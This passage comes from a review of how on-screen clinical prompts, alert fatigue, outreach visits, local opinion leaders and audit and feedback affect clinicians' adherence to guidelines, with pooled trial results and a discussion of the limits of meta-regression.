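### Features that predict larger effects, and why they explain so little

Kwan and colleagues compared trials with a given feature to trials without it. The differences below are in percentage points and are added to the effect in trials without the feature.

| Feature | Extra gain (95% confidence interval) |
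|---|---|
| Clinician must acknowledge the prompt and record a reason for declining | +4.8 (0.1 to 9.6) |
| Clinician can carry out the action from the prompt itself | +4.4 (0.9 to 7.9) |
| Designers took alert fatigue into account | +1.7 (−3.5 to 6.8) |
| Children's care | +14.7 (8.4 to 21.0) |
| Fewer patients than the median trial | +3.7 (0.2 to 7.3) |
| Trial in the United States | +3.7 (0.0 to 7.4) |
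| Low baseline adherence, after allowing for children's care | +3.2 (0.0 to 6.4) |

The first two features make sense, because a clinician who has to type a reason must at least read the prompt, and a button that places the order saves several clicks. Arditi and colleagues found something similar with paper reminders, where those with space for a response had a median gain of 13.7 points, against 4.3 for those without. But when Kwan and colleagues analysed several features together, neither of the first two remained in the final model, which kept only children's care and low baseline adherence. When researchers test many features, a few will also look important by chance, and an interval that starts at 0.1 is weak evidence.

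One possible reason for the larger gains in small trials is that small trials with poor results went unpublished. Another is that the people who built the prompt gave a handful of clinics more help than they could give fifty. Either way, a service that rolls out a prompt widely should expect a smaller gain than the average.

The difference is largest in children's care, but this may reflect where the trials took place rather than the patients' age. Many were at large university centres with mature computer systems, and the 2009 review had found larger effects at institutions with long experience of such systems. Kwan and colleagues no longer found that association when they looked again with many more trials.

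Children's care and low baseline adherence were both associated with larger effects, but including them in the model left the heterogeneity essentially unchanged. A feature can shift the average effect while explaining little of the variation between trials. The confidence interval and the I² of 76% together imply, very roughly, that true effects vary between trials with a standard deviation of 9 points, or a variance of 81. If half the trials had low baseline adherence and gained 3.2 points more than the other half, each half would lie 1.6 points from the overall mean. This would account for a variance of 1.6², or 2.6, which is about 3% of 81. Children's care was associated with a much larger difference, but its wide confidence interval suggests that few trials were involved.

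A hospital that adds a prompt for a badly neglected practice therefore has somewhat better prospects than average, but it can't predict whether it will gain nothing or 15 points. Kwan and colleagues call the process "largely a case of trial and error". They suspect that the results depend heavily on factors the trials rarely reported, such as how many alerts appear at each visit, how busy the clinicians are and how well they know the system.

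They also think that hospitals often choose a pop-up because it is easy to install, without asking why clinicians depart from the guideline. Their example is a prompt that lists the approved uses of a broad-spectrum antibiotic. The problem isn't that the doctor lacks this information, but that the doctor is worried about a very sick patient getting worse, and antibiotic resistance in the wider population is a remote concern at that moment.

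### Alert fatigue

Clinicians who see many irrelevant prompts may start to dismiss all prompts, including important ones. Researchers call this alert fatigue. The usual evidence for it is the override rate, the share of alerts that clinicians dismiss and then proceed as planned. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) pooled studies of alerts that warn of a harmful interaction between two drugs. Clinicians overrode 79.8% of these alerts (95% confidence interval 73.0% to 86.7%), and the rates in individual studies ranged from 55.4% to 95.7%.

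The high override rate shows that most of these alerts leave the order unchanged, but it does not prove fatigue or show how many orders should have changed. The alert may be wrong for the patient, or the doctor may know about the risk and have a plan for it. "Will monitor" was one of the most common reasons clinicians gave for overriding. Estimates of the share of overrides that were inappropriate ranged from 3.2% to over 90%, too wide a range to be of much use, and O'Sullivan and colleagues found no consistent measure of alert fatigue.

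Interaction alerts have some effect despite the overrides. Holbrook, Silva and colleagues (2025) reviewed eight studies in *Effect of electronic drug-drug interaction alerts on patient and clinician outcomes* and found a modest influence on prescribing (odds ratio 2.08). The confidence interval, 1.01 to 4.27, only just excludes no effect.

Alert fatigue may be one reason why the average effect of decision support is small, but the trials are badly suited to testing this. Only 19 of the 129 trials that Kwan and colleagues reviewed mentioned alert fatigue in their design. Trials also usually measure a new prompt's effect only on the practice it targets. If the new prompt makes clinicians pay less attention to older prompts, adherence to other recommendations will fall, and the trial will miss this unless the researchers measure that adherence too.

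### Prompts that block the order

Designers can make a prompt much harder to dismiss. A "hard stop" blocks an order, and a nearly hard stop lets it through only after an extra step, such as a call to the pharmacy. In 2006 and 2007, researchers at two academic medical centres in Philadelphia tested a nearly hard stop against standard practice. The alert appeared when a clinician tried to combine warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, which can make warfarin cause serious bleeding.

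According to Penn Medicine, the University of Pennsylvania's health system, clinicians gave up the order after 57.2% of alerts in the intervention group and 13.5% in the control group. The difference of almost 44 percentage points is about ten times the median effect of on-screen reminders.

The university's ethics board stopped the trial after six months. Four patients in the nearly-hard-stop group had gone without warfarin or the antibiotic when they needed it, although none came to harm. The trial's measure of success could not have revealed the problem, because it counted a "desired response" whenever the clinician did not reorder the drug within 10 minutes, even if the patient needed both drugs. Blocking therefore makes most sense for orders that are almost never right. Where exceptions are common, asking for a reason is safer, though it will probably change fewer orders.

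Prompts that don't block any action may also do harm. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* (2024) describes a 2021 trial of alerts for acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. In non-teaching hospitals, death rates were higher with the alerts than with usual care. This result comes from one group of hospitals and may be due to chance, but few trials of reminders have looked for harm. None of the studies in Cochrane's two reviews of paper reminders reported on harm.

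### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Recent reviews cover narrower questions than the 2020 meta-analysis, and none of those described here gives a new average in percentage points for all on-screen prompts. The mean of 5.8 points is still the best general estimate, and the newer randomised trials give little reason to raise it.

*The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* (2025) provides weaker evidence for alerts than its overall result suggests. It covers 69 studies of alerts at the moment of prescribing, of which 58 (84%) reported a benefit. Only 13 of the studies were randomised trials, and 8 of those (62%) reported a benefit, compared with 50 of the other 56 (89%), most of which compared prescribing before and after the alert. Some of the improvements in these weaker studies would probably have happened without alerts. The number of studies reporting a benefit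 also doesn't show how large the benefit was, since a very large trial can detect a gain too small to matter.

The same figures are relevant to a criticism of the 2020 meta-analysis. Sarkar and Samal (2020), in *How effective are clinical decision support systems?*, pointed out that restricting it to controlled trials might have excluded innovative systems that could not be randomised. That is possible, but adding uncontrolled studies would probably have raised the average partly through bias, with no way to tell how much of the increase was real.

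Trials of prompts about cholesterol treatment have had mixed results. *Learnings from Implementation Strategies to Improve Lipid Management* (2025) describes three cluster trials in the United States. Prompts led to more new statin prescriptions in a trial of 28 primary care practices but made no difference in a trial of 82 cardiologists. In a trial of 96 heart and internal medicine clinicians, more patients had their treatment stepped up with prompts than without them, but the difference was not statistically significant.

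*Enhancing goals of care discussions* (2026) found a much larger effect in a meta-analysis of "nudges", which change how a choice is presented but leave the clinician free to decide. These nudges encouraged clinicians to talk with patients about what the patients want from their treatment. The odds of a recorded discussion were 3.3 times higher with a nudge. If 10% of patients had a recorded discussion without a nudge, about 27% would have one with it. According to the meta-analysis, the estimate may be optimistic because many of the studies were at risk of bias. The outcome was also measured from the record, and a nudge may change what clinicians write down more than what they discuss.

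Some researchers have hoped to avoid the weaknesses of reminders by changing the default, the option that takes effect unless the clinician picks another. Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, summarised a 2021 review in which changes to defaults were among the most effective nudges, while reminders that only gave information did not significantly change behaviour. The randomised evidence on defaults is less consistent. *Effectiveness of clinician directed default nudges* (2025) found only six trials aimed at the overuse of tests and treatments. A lower default probably greatly reduced unnecessary imaging during palliative radiotherapy. In three opioid trials, a default of 10 tablets reduced the prescribing of large packs by an average of 14.3 points, but the confidence interval ran from a fall of 51.4 points to a rise of 22.9.

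Careful design does not guarantee an effect either. *Provider comments reveal barriers to EHR nudge effectiveness* (2026) describes six on-screen tools for the care of older adults with diabetes. The designers interviewed clinicians, held a workshop and refined the tools with staff at two clinics. In a pilot at those clinics, adherence rose by about 5.1 points, close to the average in the 2020 meta-analysis. A later, larger randomised trial found no effect.

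## Pooled trials of outreach visits and local opinion leaders

Outreach visits and local opinion leaders both rely on conversation rather than on a report or a pop-up. Visits typically raise adherence by about 5 percentage points. The median gain from programmes with opinion leaders is about twice that, but it comes from only 18 trials, and most of the programmes also used other strategies.

### What happens in an outreach visit

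Researchers borrowed the outreach visit from the drug industry. *Principles of Educational Outreach ('Academic Detailing') to Improve Clinical Decision Making* (Soumerai and Avorn, 1990) reports that American drug companies employed about 28,000 sales representatives in the 1980s, roughly one for every ten doctors in office practice. A representative typically got 5 to 8 minutes with a doctor. Soumerai and Avorn interviewed former representatives and studied videotapes of them to learn which sales techniques could also be used to improve prescribing.

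The visitor starts by asking why the doctor uses a drug, because the doctor may already know the evidence. Some doctors prescribed drugs for poor circulation in the legs mainly because patients asked for them. More data on how poorly the drugs worked would not have helped these doctors, so the visitors brought a patient leaflet with space for an "exercise prescription".

Visitors make only a few points and repeat them. They also raise the arguments against their own advice. At one teaching hospital, doctors preferred the antibiotic tobramycin to gentamicin because they believed an unproven marketing claim that it did less damage to the kidneys. The visitors brought up the claim themselves and gave the doctors references to research suggesting that the two drugs did not differ meaningfully in kidney damage. When visitors want a doctor to stop a practice, they suggest an alternative. On a return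 visit, they ask how the change went, praise progress and talk through difficult cases.

Pharmacists with doctorates needed only about two days of formal training for this. They practised on one another and watched videotapes of a former sales representative trying to persuade a hostile doctor, an indifferent one and a receptive one. Avorn played all three doctors.

### The 1983 trial

The original trial of outreach visits is Avorn and Soumerai (1983), *Improving Drug-Therapy Decisions through Educational Outreach*. The researchers randomised 435 doctors in four American states to control and experimental groups to test printed materials and visits by clinical pharmacists. They targeted a painkiller (propoxyphene), an antibiotic (cephalexin) and drugs meant to improve blood flow to the brain, because doctors often prescribed these when something cheaper, safer or more effective was available.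 They used claims data from Medicaid, the American public insurance scheme for people on low incomes, to pick doctors who prescribed these drugs fairly often and to see whether the prescribing changed.

Ninety-two per cent of the doctors offered a visit accepted. Soumerai and Avorn later reported in summary that two brief visits reduced prescribing of the targeted drugs by 14% compared with the control group. This is a relative change, so if a doctor gave propoxyphene to 20 of every 100 patients in pain, a 14% cut would lower that to about 17, a drop of 3 percentage points.

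In *Predictors of physician prescribing change in an educational experiment* (1987), the same two researchers looked for characteristics that predicted a larger change in prescribing. A doctor's age and specialty made no difference, but doctors who received a second visit changed their prescribing about twice as much. Some of that difference may not be due to the visit, since doctors who made time for a second one may already have been more willing to change.

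### Reviews from 2007 and 2025

Cochrane's 2007 review of outreach visits covers 69 trials with more than 15,000 health professionals. The main result includes only the 34 comparisons, from 28 trials, that tested a programme including visits against no intervention, reported baseline adherence and were not at high risk of bias.

*Academic Detailing Interventions and Evidence-Based Prescribing* (Rome, Dancel and colleagues, 2025) covers only prescribing. Its search ran from April 2007, when Cochrane's ended, to the end of 2022 and found 118 studies. Because 56 of these had no control group, the researchers calculated effects only for the 36 studies with the lowest risk of bias, of which 32 were randomised trials.

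| Review | Practices | Results pooled | Median gain in points (interquartile range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cochrane, 2007 | All | 34 comparisons | 5.6 (3.0 to 9.0) |
| | Prescribing | 17 comparisons | 4.8 (3.0 to 6.5) |
| | Other practices | 17 comparisons | 6.0 (3.6 to 16.0) |
| Rome and colleagues, 2025 | Prescribing, 36 least biased studies | 57 outcomes | 4.0 (0.3 to 11.3) |
| | Prescribing, randomised trials only | 50 outcomes | 4.7 (0.9 to 17.4) |

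The introduction to the 2025 review gives Cochrane's result for prescribing as 5.6 points, but that is the median for all practices. The prescribing median, 4.8 points, is the right figure for comparison.

The typical effect on prescribing has hardly changed. The fall from 4.8 to 4.0 points comes mostly from the few non-randomised studies in the later review, which had a median of only 0.2 points. In the randomised trials alone, the median was 4.7. Some of the non-randomised studies measured prescribing in a way that makes any change look tiny. In a Norwegian study, for example, visits reduced monthly use of the painkiller diclofenac by 1.4 prescriptions per 1,000 inhabitants in one city. That counts as only 0.14 percentage points because the measure included all inhabitants, most of whom would never have taken the drug.

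The spread of results has changed much more. In the 2007 review, three quarters of the prescribing comparisons showed a gain of at least 3 points, whereas about a quarter of audit and feedback results showed no gain. Visits about prescribing therefore seemed to bring a small but dependable improvement. In the later studies, a quarter of outcomes improved by 0.3 points or less and another quarter by more than 11.3 points.

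Part of this difference is due to method. Rome and colleagues counted each outcome separately, which usually gives a wider spread than one figure per comparison. They also included trials in which the control group received some intervention, such as a mailed report on the doctor's own prescribing, which reduces the added effect of a visit. Even so, a health service can no longer expect results within the narrow range from 2007.

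Even in the 2007 Cochrane review, the gains varied widely for practices other than prescribing, such as screening. The reviewers tested eight possible explanations for this variation and found none convincing, but with only 31 comparisons they had little chance of identifying one.

### How often visits work, and whether they work alone

In the 2025 review's main result, 69% of the 36 studies found a significant improvement in at least one prescribing outcome. This is a generous test, because a study with four outcomes has four chances to pass. Half of the studies (18) found significant improvements in every outcome they measured, 7 in only some, and 11 in none.

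A trial in 178 English general practices had mixed results. It tested the same package (a pharmacist's visit, feedback and on-screen prompts) on four problems. Risky prescribing of anti-inflammatory painkillers and of drugs that prevent blood clots fell by 1.1 points. The package did not improve diabetes control, blood pressure control or the use of anticoagulants for an irregular heartbeat. Diabetes and blood pressure control are harder to change than a prescription because they depend on the patient's body and habits as well as the doctor's decisions.

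Twenty-six of the 36 studies combined the visits with other strategies, most often audit and feedback. The median gain was 5.4 points for outcomes in these programmes and 1.6 points for visits alone, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.15). The share of outcomes with statistically significant results differed more clearly, at 68% for the combined programmes and 34% for visits alone (p = 0.007), but this test treats outcomes from the same study as independent, which exaggerates the certainty. The effect of a visit on its own may well be smaller than the pooled medians suggest.

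Visits had the smallest effect in mental health care, where the median gain was 0.9 points, compared with 6.5 for antibiotics, although differences between clinical areas could be due to chance. Trials in nursing homes in Ontario and Connecticut found no significant effect on the use of antipsychotics. Soumerai and Avorn had noted in 1990 that some doctors prescribe tranquillisers to quiet patients with dementia because nursing home staff ask for them. This may explain the result, since a visit about the evidence doesn't make those patients easier to look after.

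Several of the people who evaluate outreach visits also run or promote them. Avorn is the last author of the 2025 review, and the authors' affiliations include Alosa Health, an organisation that provides academic detailing and traces the approach to Avorn's 1983 trial. The review began as a project for the US Veterans Health Administration, which has a large outreach programme. The authors did not register their methods in advance. These are reasons to rely on the review's medians, which are close to Cochrane's, more than on its description of the evidence as "compelling".

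### A gain of 48.5 points in Nepal and 1.5 in Scotland

Two of the randomised trials that Rome and colleagues rated at low risk of bias had very different results. In Nepal, Khanal and colleagues (2013) randomised 235 primary care providers in a trial to improve the treatment of children with diarrhoea. Trained visitors met each provider once a month for four months, for less than half an hour each time, and used no other strategy. Adherence to the guideline rose by 48.5 percentage points compared with usual care.

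In Scotland, Dreischulte and colleagues (2016) tried to reduce high-risk prescribing of anti-inflammatory painkillers and antiplatelet drugs in 34 general practices. A pharmacist held a one-hour session at each practice. The practices also received newsletters, software for finding patients at risk and a small payment for reviewing those patients' records. All the practices received the programme, starting in random order so that the researchers could compare prescribing before and after each one started. High-risk prescribing fell by 1.5 percentage points.

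The trials differed most in how much room there was for improvement. The Scottish trial also reported an odds ratio of 0.63, and the two figures together imply that only about 4% of patients were getting a high-risk prescription before the programme. A perfect programme could therefore have gained only about 4 percentage points, and this one prevented over a third of the high-risk prescriptions. The gain of 48.5 points in Nepal was possible only because at least half of the children had not been getting the recommended treatment.

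Room for improvement doesn't fully explain the difference between the two results, because the Nepalese programme also had a much larger relative effect. Its gap of 48.5 points corresponds to an odds ratio of at least 8, whatever the baseline, while the Scottish result, inverted so that higher is better, is an odds ratio of about 1.6.

The extra strategies can't explain the difference, because the Scottish practices had more of them. The number of visits may have mattered, and so may seeing each provider individually, as the visitors in Nepal did. The task in Nepal was probably also simpler. Diarrhoea in young children has a standard treatment that a provider can learn once and use many times, whereas a Scottish doctor had to review patients one by one and decide whether each could do without a drug that was helping them. A health service whose doctors already follow a guideline most of the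 time should expect a result closer to Scotland's.

### How researchers find opinion leaders

Drug companies used opinion leaders as well as visits. According to Soumerai and Avorn, sales representatives sought out respected local doctors who adopted new drugs early, and mentioned their names when visiting other doctors.

Health researchers usually find opinion leaders by giving staff a questionnaire that asks which colleagues are knowledgeable, good at teaching and humane. They then choose the people with the most nominations. Response rates ranged from 30% to 67% in the seven trials in the 2019 Cochrane review that reported them, so only a minority of staff may have nominated the chosen leader.

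In eight of the 24 trials in that review, researchers used a quicker method, asking a few well-placed people which colleagues were influential. Flodgren and colleagues found almost the same median gain with this method (11 points) as with the questionnaire (10 points). But no trial compared the two directly, and different methods can identify different people. A colleague whom others consult about cancer may have no influence on diabetes care, and influence can fade, so a health service may have to repeat the search for each new topic.

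Once chosen, the leaders usually get some training and then teach their colleagues. In an early American programme on arthritis care, they waited for what the researchers called "teachable moments", when a colleague asked for advice about a related case. Leaders in other trials gave lectures, ran tutorials or coached colleagues one to one. The programmes lasted from a week to 18 months, with a median of seven months.

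What else the leaders did is often unknown. Only six of the 24 trials clearly described how often leaders were in contact with their colleagues, and 16 gave no description at all.

### Results for opinion leaders

Eighteen of the 24 trials reported adherence in a form the reviewers could use. The main result combines all 18, regardless of what else the leaders' group received or what the control group received. The other rows separate the trials by type of comparison, and some trials appear in more than one row.

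| Comparison | Trials | Median gain in points (interquartile range) |
|---|---|---|
| Any programme with opinion leaders, against any control | 18 | 10.8 (3.5 to 14.6) |
| Opinion leaders alone, against no intervention | 5 | 9.15 (−0.3 to 15) |
| Opinion leaders alone, against another single strategy | 2 | 13.8 (full range 12 to 15.5) |
| Opinion leaders plus other strategies, against the same strategies | 5 | 7.1 (−1.4 to 19) |
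| Opinion leaders plus other strategies, against no intervention | 10 | 10.25 (0.6 to 15.75) |

Two of these comparisons isolate the effect of opinion leaders: leaders alone against no intervention (9.15 points), and leaders added to strategies that both groups received (7.1 points). These are better estimates of a leader's effect than 10.8 points, but each comes from only five trials, and three of the five trials of leaders alone were at high risk of bias. Of the two trials in the third row, one compared leaders with lectures on six wards of one hospital, and the other compared leaders with audit and feedback.

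The lower quartiles of −0.3 and −1.4 mean that adherence was slightly worse with opinion leaders in at least one trial of each group. With only five trials, a lower quartile depends mostly on the two weakest results, so it is weak evidence of how often this would happen elsewhere. Flodgren and colleagues looked for explanations in the trials. In one, the leaders had 14 aspects of arthritis care to promote and may have concentrated on some at the expense of others. In another, nurses tried to reduce the use of epidural anaesthesia during labour, but many women may have wanted an epidural. That trial didn't report how the hospitals compared at the start, so the worse result could also reflect a difference that already existed.

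Poor methods don't seem to have inflated the overall result. The median gain was 11.5 points in trials at low risk of bias and 11.0 in the others.

Individual outcomes varied much more than the medians. SUPPORT Summaries (2016), a series of short guides to systematic reviews, summarises the previous edition of the Cochrane review, from 2011. The median gain was 12 points, but single outcomes ranged from a fall of 15 points to a rise of 72. SUPPORT Summaries lowered the certainty of the evidence because of this variation, but the 2019 reviewers chose not to.

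### The trial in Argentina and Uruguay

The rise of 72 points almost certainly comes from a trial in South American maternity hospitals, *A Behavioral Intervention to Improve Obstetrical Care* (Althabe, Buekens and colleagues, 2008). The researchers wanted more women to get an injection of oxytocin just after the birth, which makes the womb contract and prevents heavy bleeding. Hardly any women in these hospitals got it. The researchers also wanted fewer episiotomies, surgical cuts to widen the birth canal. Doctors and midwives often made these cuts routinely, although routine use does more harm than good.

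Nineteen public hospitals took part, 17 in Argentina and 2 in Uruguay. The researchers accepted only hospitals that used oxytocin in this way in at most 25% of births and episiotomy in more than 20%, so there was plenty of room for improvement. Before collecting baseline data, they held seminars on both practices at all the hospitals, so the seminars could not explain any difference between the groups. They then randomised ten hospitals to the programme and nine to no intervention.

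The programme lasted 18 months and used all four of the strategies that this report covers:

- **Opinion leaders:** Staff at each hospital filled in a questionnaire to nominate a team of three to six doctors and midwives. The trial's protocol, Althabe, Buekens and colleagues (2005), *A cluster randomized controlled trial of a behavioral intervention*, also let the head of department add one person. The teams spent five days at a workshop, where they learned to assess research, wrote their own guidelines and practised persuading colleagues.
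- **Visits:** Back at the hospital, the leaders talked to the other birth attendants, asked what stood in the way of the guidelines and trained them in the techniques.
- **Reminders:** The teams put these up in the delivery wards, on clinical records and inside the surgical packs that staff opened for each birth.
- **Audit and feedback:** Every month the teams reported the hospital's rates of both practices.

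A regional coordinator also met each team monthly to check that it had done all this.

| Median rate across hospitals | Before | End of programme | One year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxytocin, programme hospitals | 2.1% | 83.6% | 73.3% |
| Oxytocin, control hospitals | 2.6% | 12.3% | 7.1% |
| Episiotomy, programme hospitals | 41.1% | 29.9% | 28.1% |
| Episiotomy, control hospitals | 43.5% | 44.5% | 45.1% |

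Althabe and colleagues calculated the change at each hospital and compared the median changes in the two groups. By this measure, the programme raised oxytocin use by 67.5 percentage points (95% confidence interval 38.9 to 87.1) and reduced episiotomy by 10.9 points (5.8 to 16.1). Oxytocin use rose by more than 50 points at nine of the ten programme hospitals, so the result did not depend on one or two of them.

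The effect also lasted for a year after the programme ended, although the confidence interval for oxytocin at that point was very wide (−3.8 to 80.0) because there were so few hospitals.

The same leaders in the same hospitals increased oxytocin use by six times as much as they reduced episiotomy. Althabe and colleagues suggest that adopting a new practice may be easier than giving up an old one. An oxytocin injection is also a single step that suits almost every birth, while staff have to judge each time whether to perform an episiotomy. The baseline rates also mattered, because oxytocin use could rise by almost 98 percentage points, while episiotomy could fall by at most 41.

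The rate of heavy bleeding (500 ml or more) also fell, from 18.6% to 6.9% in the programme hospitals and from 9.8% to 8.1% in the control hospitals. Althabe and colleagues report this as a relative reduction of 45%. However, the programme hospitals started with nearly twice the rate of the control hospitals and ended close to them, so part of the fall may reflect a chance difference at the start that evened out, although oxytocin is known to prevent bleeding.

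After the 18 months, the researchers offered the control hospitals the whole programme except the coordinators. Six of the nine held a workshop for two or three people chosen by the head of department, and none did anything more. Their rates did not improve. This suggests that the coordinators were important, and perhaps that leaders chosen by their peers were too, although the comparison was not randomised.

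### Why 10.8 points does not show that opinion leaders beat feedback

The median gain of 10.8 points for opinion leaders is four times the current median of 2.7 for audit and feedback. Much of that gap comes from how reviewers calculated the two figures. Flodgren and colleagues took one figure from each trial, based on its main outcomes, whereas the feedback reviewers now count every practice that a trial targeted. The most comparable figure for feedback is the median of 4.4 points from an unweighted reanalysis of the 2012 review.

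A gap between 4.4 and 10.8 points would still be important if it were real, but 18 trials are too few to tell. With 18 results, a 95% confidence interval for the median runs from about the fifth-lowest to the fifth-highest. This is almost the same as the interquartile range, so the true median could plausibly be anywhere from about 3.5 to 14.6 points. Both the 4.4 points for feedback and the 5.6 points for outreach visits fall in that range.

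The programmes also overlap, because in most of the trials the leaders worked alongside other strategies, often including feedback. The South American trial is the clearest case, since Flodgren and colleagues include it as a trial of opinion leaders and Rome and colleagues as a trial of outreach visits. The opinion leader review's method gives it a gain of about 42 points, halfway between the results for oxytocin and episiotomy. That figure barely affects the median of 10.8, which would be much the same if the gain had been 15. But nobody can say how much of the 42 points came from the leaders, the visits, the reminders, the monthly reports or the coordinators.

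Twenty of the 24 opinion leader trials took place in the United States or Canada, and 17 were in hospitals, while most feedback trials were in primary care. Some researchers expect opinion leaders to have more influence in hospitals, where staff see one another every day, than among family doctors who work in separate practices. The trials provide almost no evidence from poorer countries. The reviewers describe all the trials as coming from high-income countries, although neither Argentina nor Uruguay was in that group when the South American trial began.

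Only trials that randomise professionals to one strategy or the other can show which works better, and the review contains just one trial comparing opinion leaders with feedback. A health service that chose opinion leaders because of the median would also be doing so without cost data, since none of the 24 trials reported any. A doctor who spends a week at a workshop and then months training colleagues also has less time for patients.

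## Head-to-head trials and comparisons across trials: what makes an effect larger

The table gives the main pooled result for each of the four strategies. All the figures come from Cochrane reviews, which cover the three kinds of reminder separately.

| Strategy | Results pooled | What the trials compared | Search ended | Median gain in points (interquartile range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit and feedback | 558 outcomes from 177 trials | Groups with feedback against groups without | 2020 | 2.7 (0.0 to 8.6) |
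| Reminders on screen | 32 comparisons from 28 trials | Reminders alone against usual care, or added to another strategy | 2008 | 4.2 (0.8 to 18.8) |
| Outreach visits | 34 comparisons from 28 trials | Programmes with visits against no intervention | 2007 | 5.6 (3.0 to 9.0) |
| Computer-generated reminders on paper | 40 comparisons from 34 trials | Reminders alone against usual care, or added to another strategy | 2016 | 6.8 (3.8 to 17.5) |
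| Manual reminders on paper | 39 comparisons | Reminders alone against usual care | 2018 | 8.45 (2.54 to 20.58) |
| Local opinion leaders | 18 trials | Any programme with opinion leaders against any control | 2018 | 10.8 (3.5 to 14.6) |

The order of these results, with opinion leaders at the top and feedback at the bottom, is a poor guide to which intervention works best. Feedback would rank third on its median of 7 points from the 2003 edition of the same review. It is now last largely because the reviewers changed which trials and outcomes they counted. The trials also differ from row to row in what the control groups received, what else the clinicians received and how hard the targeted practices were to change.

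*Interventions to improve adherence to cardiovascular disease guidelines* allows a fairer comparison of feedback and outreach visits because it applied one method to one clinical field. The pooled odds ratio for adherence was 1.39 for feedback (six trials, 95% confidence interval 0.88 to 2.21) and 1.32 for visits (four trials, 0.88 to 1.96). The two estimates are almost the same, and both intervals include no effect.

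Results vary more within each row than the medians do between rows, so a health service may gain more from running its chosen strategy well than from switching to another. Most of the research on how to run a strategy well is about feedback.

### How meta-regression works and how it can mislead

Reviewers usually look for the ingredients of success with a meta-regression. They treat each trial as one data point and fit an equation such as:

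effect of the trial = *a* + *b* × (feedback was repeated) + *c* × (baseline adherence)

Among trials with the same baseline, *b* estimates how many points larger the effect is in those that repeated the feedback than in those that gave it once.

Trials were not randomly assigned to repeat their feedback. The researchers chose whether to repeat it, and their reasons, which may have included the difficulty of the task, may also have affected the results.

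| | Feedback given once | Feedback repeated |
|---|---|---|
| Easy task | 8 points (8 trials) | 10 points (2 trials) |
| Hard task | 1 point (2 trials) | 3 points (8 trials) |
| Average across trials | **6.6 points** | **4.4 points** |

Repeating feedback adds 2 points whether the task is easy or hard. Yet the average effect is 2.2 points lower in trials with repeated feedback than in those without it, because these researchers mostly repeated feedback when the task was hard. A meta-regression could correct for this only if the reviewers had a good measure of difficulty. In their 2014 analysis, Ivers and colleagues warn of this "ecological fallacy", in which a pattern across trials need not hold within any of them.

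The results can also change with small decisions about which trials to include. Ivers, Sales and colleagues (2014), in *No more ‘business as usual’ with audit and feedback interventions*, report that Cochrane's 2012 edition found little difference between physicians and other professionals, but a larger effect when feedback was both spoken and written. The 2014 analysis drew on the same collection of trials but included those at high risk of bias. It estimated an effect of 11.0 points for physicians and 23.7 for others (p < 0.001), and the format of the feedback no longer made a clear difference (p = 0.386).

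A head-to-head trial avoids these problems by randomising professionals to two versions of the same programme. These trials are much rarer, so most advice on designing feedback still comes from meta-regression.

### Features linked to larger effects of feedback

For the current edition, Cochrane's reviewers chose in advance which features to test, and they allowed for baseline adherence and the number of co-interventions. They describe these analyses as exploratory. The table compares their findings with those from 2014.

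| Feature | 2014 analysis | Current Cochrane edition |
|---|---|---|
| Low baseline adherence | Larger effect | Larger effect |
| Feedback involves a respected colleague or a local champion the recipient knows | Larger effect | Larger effect |
| Action plan | Larger effect only with an explicit goal | Larger effect |
| Interactive delivery, or speech as well as writing | No clear difference | Larger effect |
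| Data on the individual instead of the team | Not tested | Larger effect |
| Comparison with top performers or a benchmark | Not tested | Larger effect |
| Help with using the feedback ("facilitation") | Not tested | Larger effect |
| Comparison with the average of all peers | Not tested | No clear difference |
| Number of measures in the report | Not tested | No clear difference |
| Recipients help to write the action plan | Not tested | No clear difference |
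| Repeated feedback | Larger effect | **Smaller effect** |

Low baseline adherence is the most dependable of these factors, since earlier editions of the review also linked it to larger effects. It is also the easiest to use, because a service can measure adherence first and skip the practices that clinicians already follow. The review linked larger effects to comparison with top performers but not to comparison with the average, and these two results fit together. A doctor who scores slightly above average may see nothing to fix, even if the best colleagues do far better.

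There is less evidence for action plans than the usual advice to include them suggests. In the 2014 analysis, the estimated effect was 23.2 points with both a goal and a plan, 17.2 with a plan alone, 10.9 with a goal alone and 18.2 with neither. A plan alone was no better than having neither, and the figure for both together came from only four comparisons. The current edition links action plans in general to larger effects, which the 2014 analysis did not.

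"Facilitation" is hard to act on for a different reason. The term covers many activities, including training in how to use feedback and help with setting goals, so a hospital that adds facilitation still has to decide what its facilitators will do. *Exploring the content and delivery of feedback facilitation co-interventions* (2024) examined 104 facilitation programmes from the trials in Cochrane's review and found 26 different strategies among them.

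### Why repeated feedback went from better to worse

Researchers had good reason to expect repetition to help. Ivers and Foy point out that reports that keep showing the same gap are harder for a clinician to ignore than a single report, especially if colleagues are improving.

The 2014 analysis seemed to confirm this. The estimated effect was 27.6 points for feedback given up to weekly, 18.5 for up to monthly, 14.0 for less often than monthly and 7.5 for feedback given once. (These estimates are far above the median of 4.4 points from the same comparisons, probably because the model gives rare but successful kinds of programme as much influence as common ones. The order is more informative than the sizes.)

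But this order was not very stable. When Ivers and colleagues used only the trials published by 2002, the estimate was 10.0 points for feedback given once and 1.1 for feedback repeated less often than monthly. Sixteen more comparisons of infrequent feedback helped reverse that difference. The highest estimate, for weekly feedback, came from five comparisons.

In the current edition, which includes many more trials, repetition is associated with smaller effects. This is most likely because, as in the invented example, researchers plan several rounds of feedback when they expect a practice to be hard to change. The newer analysis also adjusts for the number of co-interventions, which the 2014 analysis did not. If trials with repeated feedback also tended to include more visits and training, some of the effect attributed to repetition in the older analysis may have come from those co-interventions.

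Repetition itself may also make feedback less effective in some programmes. Once a computer can produce a report from routine data, sending it every month costs almost nothing, and clinicians may learn to ignore it as they do pop-ups. The meta-regression cannot distinguish this from the other explanations.

Direct evidence on frequency is limited. Schwartz, Shuldiner and colleagues (2024), in *Mailed feedback to primary care physicians on antibiotic prescribing*, cite a Scottish trial in which three reports over a year worked no better than two. That is a reason not to pay for the third report, but the difference between two and three reports is much smaller than the difference between one and twelve. The current meta-regression isn't a good reason for a service to stop repeating its feedback, but a service also has little reason to expect more frequent reports to fix a programme that isn't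 working.

### What head-to-head trials support

According to Cochrane's reviewers, direct comparisons indicate that feedback works better when it compares recipients with their peers, and when it is designed to help them identify the most important clinical problems and act on them.

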